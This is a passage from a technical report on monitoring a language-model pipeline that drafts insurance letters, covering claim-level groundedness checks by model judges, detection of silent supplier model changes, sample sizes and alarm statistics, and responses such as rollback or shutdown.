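2. Software cuts the source into overlapping windows, by default 25 sentences long with 10 sentences shared between neighbours. A model judge compares each claim with each window and labels it supported, contradicted or absent. One contradiction outweighs any support elsewhere, and support in one window is enough if no window contradicts the claim.
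3. The judge tests each claim again, this time against the whole source. This step is for claims whose evidence is spread over several passages. The earlier result only helps the judge decide where to look.
4. Software combines the labels. If one claim fails, the whole reply fails.

The method would produce these results for the cellar letter:

| Claim in the draft | What the policy states | Final label |
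|---|---|---|
| The policy covers rainwater that came in under the cellar door | Page 3 defines a flood as water entering from outside; page 14 covers floods | Supported, but only by the two pages together |
| The customer pays the first €250 | The customer pays the first €500 of a flood claim | Contradicted |
| The customer has 14 days to report the damage | The deadline is 14 days | Supported |
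| The insurer will pay for a hotel | Nothing | Absent |

The first claim shows why the third step helps. No single window contains both page 3 and page 14, so the second step would label the claim absent. In the study, testing against the whole source raised the share of faulty answers caught from 66% to 72% on one set of answers. On a larger set, it made no overall difference because extra false alarms cancelled out the gain.

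Splitting the answer matters more for locating errors than for detecting that an answer is faulty. When Yu and colleagues instead asked the same model to mark errors in one pass, it still caught 63% of the faulty answers on the smaller set, but was much worse at marking the right words.

Teams don't all calculate the final score in the same way. *HalluScan* (2026) uses the share of claims that the source supports:

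$$\text{Groundedness} = \frac{\text{claims the source supports}}{\text{all claims in the answer}}$$

The cellar letter scores 0.5. A longer letter with 19 supported claims and one that misstates the excess would get a high score, 0.95, even though the customer would budget for the wrong amount. For letters like these, it is safer to use the stricter rule that one bad claim fails the whole reply.

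Some tools count only contradictions, so a claim that the source never mentions does not lower the score. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that answers with no source text scored 0.978 on such a tool, higher than the roughly 0.90 for answers with sources, because there was nothing for them to contradict. The insurer's hotel claim would pass such a check.

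The instructions to the judge also need careful reading. *RankJudge* (2026) uses a groundedness prompt that excludes most negative claims, such as "X is not Y", unless the source directly contradicts them. That is reasonable for general fact-checking, because absence is hard to prove, but the insurer's worst error is a wrong "you are not covered". If retrieval has missed the clause that grants the cover, nothing in the source contradicts that statement, so the judge would skip the most important sentence in the letter.

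### How accurate the checkers are

The share of faulty answers a checker catches means little without the share of its warnings that are correct, because a checker that flags every answer will catch all the faulty ones.

| Study | Checker | Test answers | Faulty answers caught | Correct warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Four-step method, with the model GPT-4o mini | 408 | 72% | 85% |
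| Yu and colleagues | Commercial checker from Vectara | 408 | 27% | 100% |
| Yu and colleagues | Four-step method, with GPT-4o mini | 2,675 | 92% | 78% |
| Yu and colleagues | Four-step method, with the model GLM-4.7 | 2,675 | 99% | 66% |
| Chen and colleagues | One prompt to Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Test part of a set of 3,224 | 82% | 60% |

With the stronger model, GLM-4.7, the four-step method missed almost nothing on the larger set, but a third of its warnings were false. That could suit the insurer if a clerk can settle each warning in a minute, but it would not suit a system that blocks replies automatically.

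GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 3.5 are old models, and newer judges may well do better. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (October 2026) tested a frontier model on 495 claims. It used balanced accuracy, which *HalluGuard* (2025) defines as the average of the share of supported claims that a checker passes and the share of unsupported claims that it catches. Guessing would score 50%. At its high-effort setting, the frontier model scored about 74% and passed about 13% of the unsupported claims as verified. The researchers had doubts about their own set-up because another checker scored 61.6% in it, compared with its published 75.0%.

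Averages hide large differences between kinds of text. In *HalluGuard*, the open model Qwen3-32B averaged 77.6% over the 11 datasets of a common benchmark, but its scores on individual datasets ranged from 60% to 90%. Every checker in Chen and colleagues' tests also did much worse on sources of more than 5,000 characters, a length that a handful of policy clauses can easily reach.

The type of error in the test makes an even bigger difference. Chen and colleagues trained a model for the task and measured its F1, a score that combines the last two columns of the table. It scored 99.6% on false answers that another model had written on request, but between 66% and 69% on errors that models had made naturally. If the insurer tests its checker by planting obvious mistakes in old letters, it will probably get a score that is much too high.

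Some of the checkers' apparent mistakes are faults in the tests. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, found that about 16% of the examples they studied were ambiguous or mislabeled, enough to change which checkers ranked highest. The 408 answers in Yu and colleagues' smaller set originally had 86 marked errors, but the total rose to 865 when annotators reviewed them again. Under the original labels, many correct warnings would have counted as false alarms.

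Yu and colleagues relabelled the larger set themselves, but reviewed only the answers where a language model disagreed with the old labels. They spot-checked only 70 of the rest. Errors that both the first annotators and the model missed could remain and inflate the 92%.

Numerical claims need particular care. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) reports that high scores on the same benchmark mostly reflect an ability to find matching text, and that few of the benchmark's claims involve arithmetic or combining several sentences. A specialised checker did little better than guessing on mathematical claims. Insurance letters contain many excesses, limits and deadlines, so the insurer should extract these figures and compare them with the policy record by exact rule.

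The insurer also has to pay for the judge. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 agreed best with human labels but was too expensive to use on the full dataset. The insurer could run a cheap judge on every draft and a better one on the drafts that deny cover. It should measure both judges' error rates on its own letters, because those rates also affect how far anyone can trust the weekly percentage.

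### Scoring retrieval and drafting separately

A customer might get the wrong excess because retrieval returned the clause on storm damage instead of the one on floods, or because the model misread the right clause. In the first case, the draft accurately reflects the wrong clause, and someone needs to fix the search or the clause set. In the second, someone needs to change the prompt or the model.

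*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) has an example much like this one, in which an officer learns from a system that a policy covers a burst geyser (a water heater) when it doesn't. It proposes a rule based on two scores. One is groundedness, and the other is context recall, which is the share of the necessary passages that retrieval found:

- If context recall is low, retrieval failed, whatever the groundedness score.
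- If context recall is adequate and groundedness is low, the drafting failed.
- If both are adequate and the answer still looks wrong, the reference answer or the judge may be at fault, and a person should look.

For the cellar letter, the retrieval step must return both the definition on page 3 and the cover on page 14. If it returns only page 14, context recall is 50%, and the error counts as a retrieval failure under the rule even if the draft also contains an invented hotel.

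In a simulation with 600 wrong answers, the rule attributed 306 to retrieval and 260 to drafting, and left 34 undecided. It matched the planted cause in 91% of cases. Real faults are less clear-cut, and in live use both scores come from a model judge that makes mistakes. Even so, a rough attribution from the trace is a better starting point than an engineer's guess.

*A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) finds that better retrieval doesn't always lead to better answers, possibly because more text makes it harder for the model to pick out the relevant part. It also distinguishes packing failures, in which the passage with the answer is missing from the text the model receives. The insurer should therefore log the exact text sent to the model as well as the search results.

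An alarm for empty search results will catch only some of these faults. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) compared commercial systems that answer questions from documents. One of them, CustomGPT.ai, mostly declined to answer when its search found nothing. Wrong answers were rare, and usually came when the retrieved text was related to the question but didn't settle it. In the insurer's case, such text could be a clause about water damage that doesn't mention floods.

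### When the supplier changes the model

The insurer can detect unannounced changes to its supplier's model by repeatedly asking it the same questions. It can use the 500 test questions from the pre-release review, and should store each one with the clauses that the pipeline retrieved at approval.

Every week, the insurer sends each question to the model with its stored clauses, so that retrieval cannot affect the answer. It then runs the same questions through the pipeline with live retrieval. If answers change in both runs and nobody at the insurer has edited the prompt or settings, the supplier has probably changed the model or its servers. If answers change only in the second run, the cause is more likely to be the search or the clause set. If answers change in neither run but clerks are still correcting more drafts, customers may be asking about different things.

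The model rarely gives the same reply word for word, so the insurer should compare the parts that matter to a customer, such as whether the reply grants cover, what excess it gives, which clause it cites and whether it declines to answer. The number of differences between the two runs at approval shows how many to expect by chance.

New policy terms change the right answers, so staff have to update the reference answers for the full run. The run with stored clauses stays valid because the model only has to answer from the old text it is given.

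*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats change detection as a hypothesis test. It starts by assuming that the model's parameters are the same as before, then looks for evidence against that. The test can raise a false alarm or miss a real change, and asking more questions makes both errors less likely but costs more. Possible changes include further training, compression of the weights to save money, replacement with a smaller copy, and new hidden instructions from the supplier.

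The hourly checks in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* found 37 suspected changes at 29 of 189 API addresses, or about one per address every 14 months. Nearly all involved models with openly published weights, and none of the 19 OpenAI addresses showed a change. When the researchers asked four providers about suspected changes, two did not reply and two would not give details.

At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly tests with 100 multiple-choice questions would cost about 332 dollars a year, according to the same study. The study's own one-token test costs 14 cents a year and detected small changes at least as well. But only 23% of the addresses that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the token probabilities the test needs. The test also doesn't show what has changed, or whether the change affects insurance letters.

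If the supplier allows it, a sensible arrangement is to run the one-token test every hour and the 500 questions every week, and to run the questions again whenever the hourly test raises an alarm. With 2,000 tokens of clauses and 300 tokens of reply per question, one run of the 500 questions would cost about 5 dollars at the study's prices, but the staff time to read the changed answers will cost far more.

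### Pooling signals by capability

The insurer has one pipeline so far, but a hospital might use the same language model for dozens of tasks, and separate checks for each would soon become unmanageable. Kellogg and colleagues, writing about healthcare in November 2025, argue that monitoring each task separately is also wrong in principle.

The argument starts from older machine learning. A hospital that wanted to predict sepsis trained a model for that one task, on records from a limited group of patients. The model always fitted those records a little too closely, so its predictions were bound to get worse as patients and treatments changed. Monitoring therefore meant watching each model for this expected decline.

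A general language model was not trained to do a single clinical task on a single group of patients. Most clinical work already differs from its training data, so a change in the patients does not automatically worsen its performance. According to Kellogg and colleagues, its performance varies for other reasons, such as the wording of prompts, new medical knowledge and where people use it. Several tasks may also depend on the same ability in the model, so a weakness in that ability will affect all of them.

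They propose grouping tasks by capability, and list eight groups, including summarisation, translation, classification and information retrieval. In their hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model to summarise hospital stays, write notes from consultations and prepare discharge instructions. Each task has a few cases of missing information, too few to stand out. Pooling the cases shows that information goes missing when the input exceeds a certain length, so the hospital shortens long inputs for all three tasks.

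The paper doesn't estimate the cost, but the work it describes is substantial. The organisation would need a register of every use of the model, dashboards for each capability, shared rules for logging, and a central team to run them. Model judges would do the routine screening, and people would review the cases the judges flag and periodically check the judges themselves. Individual departments would lose some control over what they measure. The riskiest uses, such as treatment recommendations that no person reviews, would still need separate monitoring.

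The argument is strongest against monitoring that only looks for changes in the input data. It is weaker against the checks in the insurer's pipeline, since a groundedness check does not rely on assumptions about the model's training data. Some parts of the pipeline are also specific to one task and do go out of date, especially its set of policy clauses. Pooling results across tasks can hide faults too, because if only the discharge instructions were getting worse, good results from the other two tasks would make the decline harder to detect.

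Whether pooling helps depends on how often tasks fail together. The paper illustrates this but gives no data, though an organisation could use its own records to find out how often it happens. If the insurer later used the same model to summarise claim files and translate letters, it could keep the separate checks, record errors in the same categories for all three tasks, and add a combined weekly count for each model version. That would provide much of the benefit of pooling without a new central department, but the teams would have to agree on what counts as an error.

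### What can pass every check

The groundedness check doesn't detect errors in the source, so a draft that accurately repeats an outdated clause will pass. The test questions won't reveal the problem either if their reference answers come from the old terms. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of a faithful answer concerns only the supplied text, whether or not that text is true. Someone has to be responsible for the clause set, give every clause an expiry date and regularly compare the set with the terms the insurer currently sells.

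An answer can be correct even if the pages it cites don't support it. In *PageRecall* (2026), a system answered questions about research papers, and a judge checked each answer against its cited pages. Among the multiple-choice answers, 15 of the 16 unsupported ones were correct, compared with 22 of the 25 supported ones. Blocking the unsupported answers would have cut accuracy from 90% to 54%, because a blank counted as a wrong answer. The numbers are small, and for the insurer, blocking a draft adds time rather than reducing accuracy, because the draft goes to a clerk. Still, the results are a reason not to report groundedness to managers as a measure of correctness.

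Omissions are harder to catch, because a groundedness check tests only what the reply contains. The cellar letter could give the right excess, leave out the 14-day deadline and still get a perfect score. If an update makes the model write shorter letters, groundedness may improve while customers miss more deadlines. The insurer can test for omissions by listing the points a complete answer needs and checking whether the draft contains each one. Staff can write these lists by hand for common topics, but for unusual questions someone must first decide which of the policy's many conditions matter to this customer.

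The pipeline's records don't show what happens after the letter is sent. A customer may misread a correct reply and throw away the damaged furniture before an assessor has seen it. Naveed and colleagues note that a model's measured accuracy can stay stable while results get worse for its users or for one group of them. The insurer can link its letters to later complaints, repeat questions and claims. But to find customers who wrongly believe they have no cover, it would have to phone a sample of recipients and ask what they understood the letter to mean.

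## How many outputs to review and when to raise an alarm

The insurer's weekly figures vary partly by chance, so it needs to know how large a difference is worth acting on. Rao and colleagues quote a workshop participant who called measuring this uncertainty "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored".

### What an alarm can get wrong

An alarm is a statistical test. It goes off when the sampled outputs would be unlikely if the system were still as good as it was at approval. A false alarm is one that goes off when the system's quality has not changed. A missed change is a real decline that the test fails to detect, and the test's power is its chance of detecting a decline of a given size.

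The delay before an alarm matters too. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, describes the alarm time as the first moment when a running statistic crosses a limit. A higher limit means fewer false alarms but a longer wait after a real change. If the pipeline drafts 500 letters a day and the share of bad drafts rises from 2% to 4%, each day of delay adds ten bad drafts. But if the limit is too low, staff will investigate so many false alarms that they start to ignore all alarms.

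### A change in inputs or a fall in quality

Inputs and quality can change independently of each other. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, therefore propose separate tests for the data and for performance. Their data tests look for three kinds of change:

- **Covariate shift:** the inputs change, for example because a hospital starts to see older patients.
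- **Label shift:** an outcome becomes more or less common, as flu does with the seasons.
- **Concept drift:** the right answer for the same input changes, for example because of new medical guidelines.

Their performance test compares the score at approval, $M_0$, with the score now, $M_1$:

$$H_0: M_0 - M_1 \le \tau \qquad\qquad H_1: M_0 - M_1 > \tau$$

Here τ is the largest fall the hospital will tolerate. If accuracy was 97% at approval and τ is two points, raising the alarm requires evidence that accuracy is now below 95%. They also propose a test against a fixed minimum score, and another that can show errors concentrating in one group of patients while the average stays the same.

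In their framework, a significant change in the data triggers the performance test. Relying on that trigger alone would be risky for the insurer, because its supplier can change the model while the letters stay the same, and none of the data tests would detect this. A hospital's predictive model usually stays the same until someone retrains it. The insurer should therefore test performance on a schedule as well.

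Dolin and colleagues also consider three alternatives. A model that keeps learning in use can adapt quickly, but it must be given correct answers often and leaves auditors without a stable version to examine. Bayesian change-point detection estimates when a change happened, but it depends on reliable prior assumptions and doesn't show which patients the change affects. Conformal methods, which track how unusual new cases look, assume that the order of cases doesn't matter, but this is rarely true in a hospital.

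Their proposal covers only predictive models, such as those that score a patient's risk, and leaves language models to future work. The performance test still suits the insurer's pipeline, because a reviewer can mark each draft as good or bad.

To show the need for monitoring, Dolin and colleagues write that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA, the US medical device regulator, include a post-deployment surveillance plan. The figure comes from *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024), which examined public approval documents for 692 devices and found that 62 of the documents contained a prospective study for surveillance after release.

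The figure shows only what the public documents report. A plan is not the same as a prospective study, and a manufacturer may have a plan that the document leaves out, so the share of manufacturers that monitor their devices could be much higher. The approvals also end in 2023, before the 2025 draft FDA guidance, quoted in *From Bench to Bedside*, that says manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan".

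### The number of drafts to review

Suppose that 2% of drafts contained an unsupported claim at approval (a better baseline than the 4% in the insurer's plan), and that the insurer wants to know if this share doubles. SAS's *The POWER Procedure*, a manual for statistical software, gives the sample size for a one-sided test, which here looks only for a rise:

$$n = \left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_{\text{power}}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2$$

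The baseline rate is $p_0$, and $p_1$ is the rate the insurer wants to detect. The two *z* values come from the normal distribution. They are 1.645 for a 5% false-alarm rate and 0.842 for 80% power, so:

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.140 + 0.842 \times 0.196}{0.04 - 0.02}\right)^2 \approx 390$$

At 50 drafts a day, the review takes eight days. At ten minutes per draft, it takes 65 hours, which is roughly full-time work for one person over those eight days.

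The alarm should go off at 13 unsupported drafts out of 390, or 3.3%. An alarm set at 4% would miss a true rate of 4% about half the time, because about half of all samples would fall below it. The insurer's plan has this problem because it sets the alarm for supported drafts at 92%, so in any one week it would often miss a real fall from 96% to 92%. With a sample of 190 drafts, a threshold of about 93% would catch that fall roughly three times in four.

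NIST's *Sample sizes required* notes that this kind of formula uses the normal distribution to approximate the binomial distribution, which defect counts follow. NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator* advises switching to an exact method if the expected number of errors at baseline is below about five, and here it is 7.8. An exact calculation for an alarm threshold of 13 errors in 390 outputs gives a false-alarm rate of 5.3% and a power of 78%, so the approximation is good enough.

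The formula also assumes that the insurer knows the baseline exactly. If the 2% came from ten bad drafts in 500 test questions, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 3.6%. If it were 3%, about 40% of samples would set off the alarm even when the rate had not changed. The pilot should therefore be large, or the test should allow for uncertainty in the baseline as well as in the new sample.

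Errors also tend to come in groups. One outdated flood clause can cause the same error in every flood letter sent that week, so 50 letters from the same afternoon contain less information than 50 from different days. The insurer should spread the sample over the whole period and treat 390 as a minimum.

### When a model judge does the counting

Suppose a model judge catches 80% of bad drafts (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of good ones (its specificity). At the baseline, 1,000 drafts contain 20 bad ones and 980 good ones. The judge flags 16 of the bad drafts and 49 of the good ones, so it flags 6.5% of all drafts, and only about a quarter of those it flags are bad.

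If the share of bad drafts doubles, the judge flags 32 bad drafts and 48 good ones, or 8.0% of the total, which is only 1.5 percentage points more than the earlier 6.5%. For these two rates, the sample-size formula gives about 1,800 drafts.

| Rise in bad drafts | Drafts for a person to review | Days at 50 a day | Drafts for the judge to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 3% | 1,400 | 28 | 6,900 |
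| 2% to 4% | 390 | 8 | 1,800 |
| 2% to 6% | 120 | 3 | 470 |
| 4% to 8% | 190 | 4 | 560 |

A judge can still be faster. If it scores all 500 drafts a day, it reaches 1,800 in under four days.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the general relationship between the flagged share *f* and the true rate π, where *s* is the sensitivity and *c* the specificity:

$$f = \pi s + (1 - \pi)(1 - c)$$

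Solving for π gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

$$\pi = \frac{f + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

With 8.0% flagged, the true share of bad drafts is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 4%. This result is very sensitive to the judge's specificity, the share of good drafts it passes. With the same share flagged, 5.3% of drafts are bad if the specificity is 96%, and 2.7% are bad if it is 94%. To estimate the specificity to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, people would have to review about 1,800 good drafts.

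A low flagged share can also be misleading. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge in live use that caught only about a fifth of known defect patterns and flagged nothing in one set of conversations. The correction cannot fix a result of zero, because a judge that misses most defects may flag nothing whether defects are rare or common. Someone therefore has to read a sample of the drafts that the judge passed.

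### Combining human labels with judge scores

Recent methods use a small human-reviewed sample to correct a much larger number of judge scores. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the Rogan–Gladen correction and adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both the human-reviewed sample and the judge-scored sample. In simulations with 200 human labels, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals from the raw judge scores almost always missed it.

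Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare this correction with prediction-powered inference, which starts from the human count and adjusts it. In its tuned form, the estimate is:

$$\hat{\pi} = H + \lambda\,(J_{\text{rest}} - J_{\text{reviewed}})$$

*H* is the share of bad drafts in the human-reviewed sample. $J_{\text{reviewed}}$ is the share of that sample that the judge flagged, and $J_{\text{rest}}$ is the share of all other drafts that it flagged. The weight λ depends on how closely the judge agrees with people, and for the insurer's judge it would be about 0.24.

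Suppose reviewers find 2.5% bad drafts in their sample. The judge flagged 7.5% of that sample but only 6.5% of the rest, which suggests the sample happened to contain more bad drafts than usual. The adjusted estimate is 2.5% − 0.24 × 1%, or about 2.3%.

In tests on real human preferences between chatbot answers, Chen, Lu and colleagues found that this method's intervals were about a third as wide as those from the Rogan–Gladen correction. But the gain over human review alone can be small when errors are rare. By their variance formula, 320 human reviews combined with unlimited scores from the insurer's judge would give an estimate as precise as 390 human reviews alone. If the judge passed 99% of good drafts instead of 95%, about 200 reviews would be enough. Raising its catch rate from 80% to 90% would reduce the number of reviews needed by far less, so the insurer should first reduce the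 flags on good drafts.

The untuned version, which fixes λ at 1, would be worse than ignoring the judge. At a 2% error rate, its variance is about 2.6 times that of the human count alone.

The choice also depends on the age of the human labels. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered estimates become biased if the true error rate differs between the human-labelled sample and the new drafts. Their own correction requires only that the judge's error rates stay the same. If the insurer has labels only from approval, it should use the Rogan–Gladen correction. If people review a fresh random sample every week, the tuned method is better.

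Any correction that relies on old labels fails if the judge changes. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of human-labelled items and having the current judge rescore them at regular intervals. The items never change, so any change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels must come from the judge.

Li tested this by replacing one Gemini model with a newer, slightly more lenient one. With 200 fixed items and one rescored for every five new outputs, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 items and one rescored for every 20 new outputs, it detected the change in only 7% of runs on each dataset.

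### How false alarms multiply

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to each test. If the insurer tracks 20 measurements and tests each one every eight days, it runs about 910 tests a year. Even if nothing changes, about 46 of those tests will raise an alarm.

Checking more often makes false alarms more likely. A common practice is to rerun a test on the most recent results whenever a new one arrives. Li ran such a test at the 5% level on data with no drift, and it raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on the other. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that ordinary confidence intervals are valid only at a sample size fixed in advance. Someone who checks every day and stops at the first bad result has many chances to mistake random variation for a real problem.

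The insurer could divide the 5% among its 20 measurements and test each at 0.25%. To keep an 80% chance of detecting the same doubling, it would then need about 780 drafts, or 16 days of review. It would have about one false alarm a year across all 20 measurements.

Alternatively, it could keep the 5% level and confirm each alarm with a fresh sample before acting. That would leave two or three confirmed false alarms a year, but would detect only about 64% of doublings on the first attempt and add another eight days. Letting only three or four of the measurements raise an alarm and putting the rest in a monthly report would take less work. For severe errors, it should act without waiting for confirmation.

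### Fixed windows, control charts and continuous tests

The eight-day test uses a fixed window. It collects a set number of drafts, makes one decision and starts again. This is easy to explain and suits a scheduled review or deciding whether to approve an update. Its weakness is that it can't raise an alarm before the window ends, even if a change is disastrous.

Control charts come from factory inspection. The simplest version plots the number of bad drafts each day and raises an alarm above a limit, such as five out of 50. It works well for sudden failures but is slow to detect a modest rise, because it doesn't combine results across days. Three bad drafts every day for two weeks would never trigger it.

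A cumulative sum chart keeps a running score across the drafts reviewed. In one version, the score starts at 1, doubles with every bad draft and falls by about 2% with every good one, but never falls below 1. The chart raises an alarm when the score reaches a limit, such as 80. The team sets the limit according to how often it can tolerate a false alarm.

Tests that stay valid under continuous checking can use the same score without the floor. If the true rate is still 2%, the score stays the same on average, and a 1939 theorem by Ville shows that the chance of it ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. The team can therefore check the score after every draft and raise an alarm if it reaches 20, without pushing the false-alarm rate above 5%.

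The following figures are for 50 reviewed drafts a day, a baseline of 2%, and a change that begins just as the window or test starts.

| Method | False alarms for one measurement | Average wait if the rate rises to 4% | Average wait if it rises to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window, alarm at 13 in 390 | 2.4 a year | 10 days | 8 days |
| Daily chart, alarm at 5 in 50 | 1.2 a year | 20 days | 2 days |
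| Cumulative sum, alarm at 80 | 1.2 a year | 9 days | 2 days |
| Continuous test, alarm at 20 | At most a 5% chance, ever | 8 days | 1 to 2 days |

The continuous test looks best here partly because the change comes at the start. During a long healthy period, its score shrinks towards zero and must recover before it can raise an alarm. After 20 good days, a doubling would take more than three weeks to detect. The score shrinks less in versions that adjust their stakes to recent results. The team can also restart the test every month, but each restart adds a false-alarm risk of up to 5%.

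In Li's comparison, the continuous test detected the lenient judge more often than a method related to the cumulative sum chart did on the same data. The continuous test detected it in 97% of runs on one dataset and 83% on the other, compared with 8% and 40% for the other method, which kept false alarms to 8% or less. But the change came after only 300 of 1,200 outputs, so the continuous test had little time to lose sensitivity beforehand.

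*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a continuous test with the human-and-judge approach. The alarm goes off when a cautious low estimate of the average error rate since release exceeds a cautious high estimate of the baseline rate by more than a set tolerance. The false-alarm guarantee holds however inaccurate the machine labels are, as long as some true labels arrive in every round.

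However, the average since release reacts slowly when a system has been running for a long time. If the rate were 2% for 100 days and then rose to 4%, the average would take another 100 days to reach 3%.

For the insurer, a cumulative sum chart is probably the best everyday choice, plus a daily limit to catch sudden failures. A continuous test suits a period with a clear start, such as the pilot or the first month after a model change, when managers will want to look at the results every morning.

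### When the right answer comes late or never

For some letters, the insurer will learn whether the reply was right only when the customer makes a claim, perhaps months later. Until then it needs a substitute, such as a second clerk's verdict, just as a hospital might use readmission within 30 days in place of readmission within 90. Dolin and colleagues warn that such substitutes can become less reliable over time, so when claims do arrive, the insurer should check whether the second clerk's verdicts predicted them.

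Results that arrive late also need to be compared over equal periods. By October, letters sent in January have had nine months to lead to a dispute, while letters sent in September have had one, so the September letters will look better. Counting only disputes within 90 days of each letter removes this advantage.

The number of disputes may rise after a storm for reasons unrelated to the drafts. Banks have the same problem when a recession raises the number of defaults. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) deals with it by taking each month's number of defaults as given and testing whether the model's scores still separate the loans that default from those that don't. The insurer could similarly test whether disputes still come mainly from the drafts its checks rated doubtful.

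Customers who were wrongly refused may never claim, so waiting won't reveal these errors, and the claims that do arrive will make the pipeline look better than it is. The second clerk has to check a random sample of refusals to estimate how many were wrong.

### Rare errors and samples weighted towards risk

Random samples often miss rare errors. If one draft in 1,000 reveals another customer's details, a sample of 390 has only about a one-in-three chance of including one. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the insurer would have to review about 3,000 drafts. If it finds none in 390, the true rate could still be as high as one in 130.

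A single leak is enough to raise an alarm in the insurer's plan, so the insurer needs a better way to search for leaks rather than a statistical test. Software can compare every draft with the names and policy numbers that belong in it, and staff can examine all the mismatches.

An overall sample can also hide a problem with one topic. Suppose floods account for 5% of letters and the share of bad flood drafts jumps from 2% to 20%. The overall rate rises only to 2.9%, and the insurer would need to review about 1,700 random drafts to detect it. If it sampled flood drafts separately, it would need only 14, with an alarm if two or more were bad. In an experiment by Li where a mild decline affected only one topic, the monitor that pooled all topics never detected it at any of the three sampling rates, while the one that tracked topics separately did.

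The insurer should therefore review more of the drafts that could do the most harm, and then correct for this when it calculates the overall rate. Suppose a tenth of drafts refuse cover, and staff review 200 of these and 200 of the others. They find 12 bad refusals (6%) and three bad drafts among the rest (1.5%). Counting all 400 together gives 3.75%, which looks like a near-doubling of the baseline. Weighting each group by its share of the letters gives the right figure:

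$$0.1 \times 6\% + 0.9 \times 1.5\% = 1.95\%$$

The overall estimate is slightly less precise than one from a simple random sample of 400, but the insurer has 200 reviewed refusals instead of about 40. For more complicated sampling plans, Chen, Lu and colleagues describe a general version that divides each human correction by the draft's chance of selection, so the insurer must record that chance for every draft when sampling.

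The judge's flags shouldn't determine the whole sample. In Li's experiments, rules that used a cheap judge's scores to choose items for closer review either wasted money or failed, because the judge couldn't detect the decline. Every type of draft needs some chance of selection, including those the judge rates as perfect.

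## Answering an alarm and approving a change

An alarm means that a measurement has crossed its threshold, but the cause could be anything from a broken search index to a stricter judge. The insurer responds in six steps: it confirms the signal, limits the harm, finds the stage at fault, fixes it or goes back to an earlier version, retests against the baseline, and decides whether the change needs a new pre-release review. If the alarm is serious, the insurer should limit the harm first. For example, if a draft contains another customer's policy number, it should stop the pipeline and then confirm the leak.

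### Confirming the signal

Suppose the model judge rates 90% of this week's drafts as fully supported, down from 96% at approval. The threshold already allows for chance, so the main remaining question is whether the judge has changed. Rescoring the fixed set of human-labelled drafts can show whether it has. But *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that fixed cases cannot show whether a judge is still reliable on the current mix of cases, so someone also has to read fresh drafts.

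Complaints can also raise an alarm, even when the metrics look normal. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how users of OpenAI's coding tool Codex complained for weeks while the team's own use and main product metrics showed nothing wrong. The company moved all its staff to the setup customers used. It also improved the feedback command so that engineers could trace a report to the hardware behind it, and removed more than 60 feature flags, the switches that turn parts of the software on or off. A small group then spent a week testing one possible cause after another.

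The group found several minor faults but no single large one. The minor faults included slightly worse results on older hardware and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in under 0.25% of sessions. The insurer should be prepared for the same result and at least make sure the staff who investigate complaints use the same version as the clerks.

### Choosing how to limit the harm

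| Response | When it fits | In the insurer's pipeline | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra human check | A person can see the error in the draft, and there are enough people to look | A second clerk reads every reply about floods | Reviewers get tired and miss errors |
| Reduced function | The fault affects a type of case that software can recognise | Clerks write the flood replies themselves | The fault may reach further than it seems |
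| Rollback | The trouble began with a known change, and the earlier version is available and still suits today's cases | Last month's prompt returns | Old faults return with it |
| Shutdown | The next error could do serious harm that nobody can undo, or nobody knows how far a serious fault reaches | All drafting stops after a leak | Customers wait longer |

In a serious case, the insurer should start at the bottom of the table and move up only when it has a reason to, because it can restart a pipeline more easily than it can recall letters.

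The extra check is the least disruptive response but can require many staff. Under the insurer's plan, a second clerk checks every draft if the supported share falls below 92%. With 500 drafts a day at ten minutes each, this would take about 83 hours of work a day, or more than ten full-time clerks. Checking only the flood drafts, normally 5% of the total, would take about four hours. The plan should therefore specify a narrower check, or a switch to reduced function when the fault is widespread.

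Shutting down the system can also harm customers. A customer with a flooded cellar has 14 days to report the damage and might miss the deadline while waiting for a reply. The insurer could send a fixed acknowledgement that gives the deadline and needs no language model.

A rollback works only if the insurer has kept the old prompt and settings and the supplier still offers the old model. It should usually keep the current policy clauses, since restoring last year's would create new errors. The owner should rehearse the rollback before launch to find out how long it takes.

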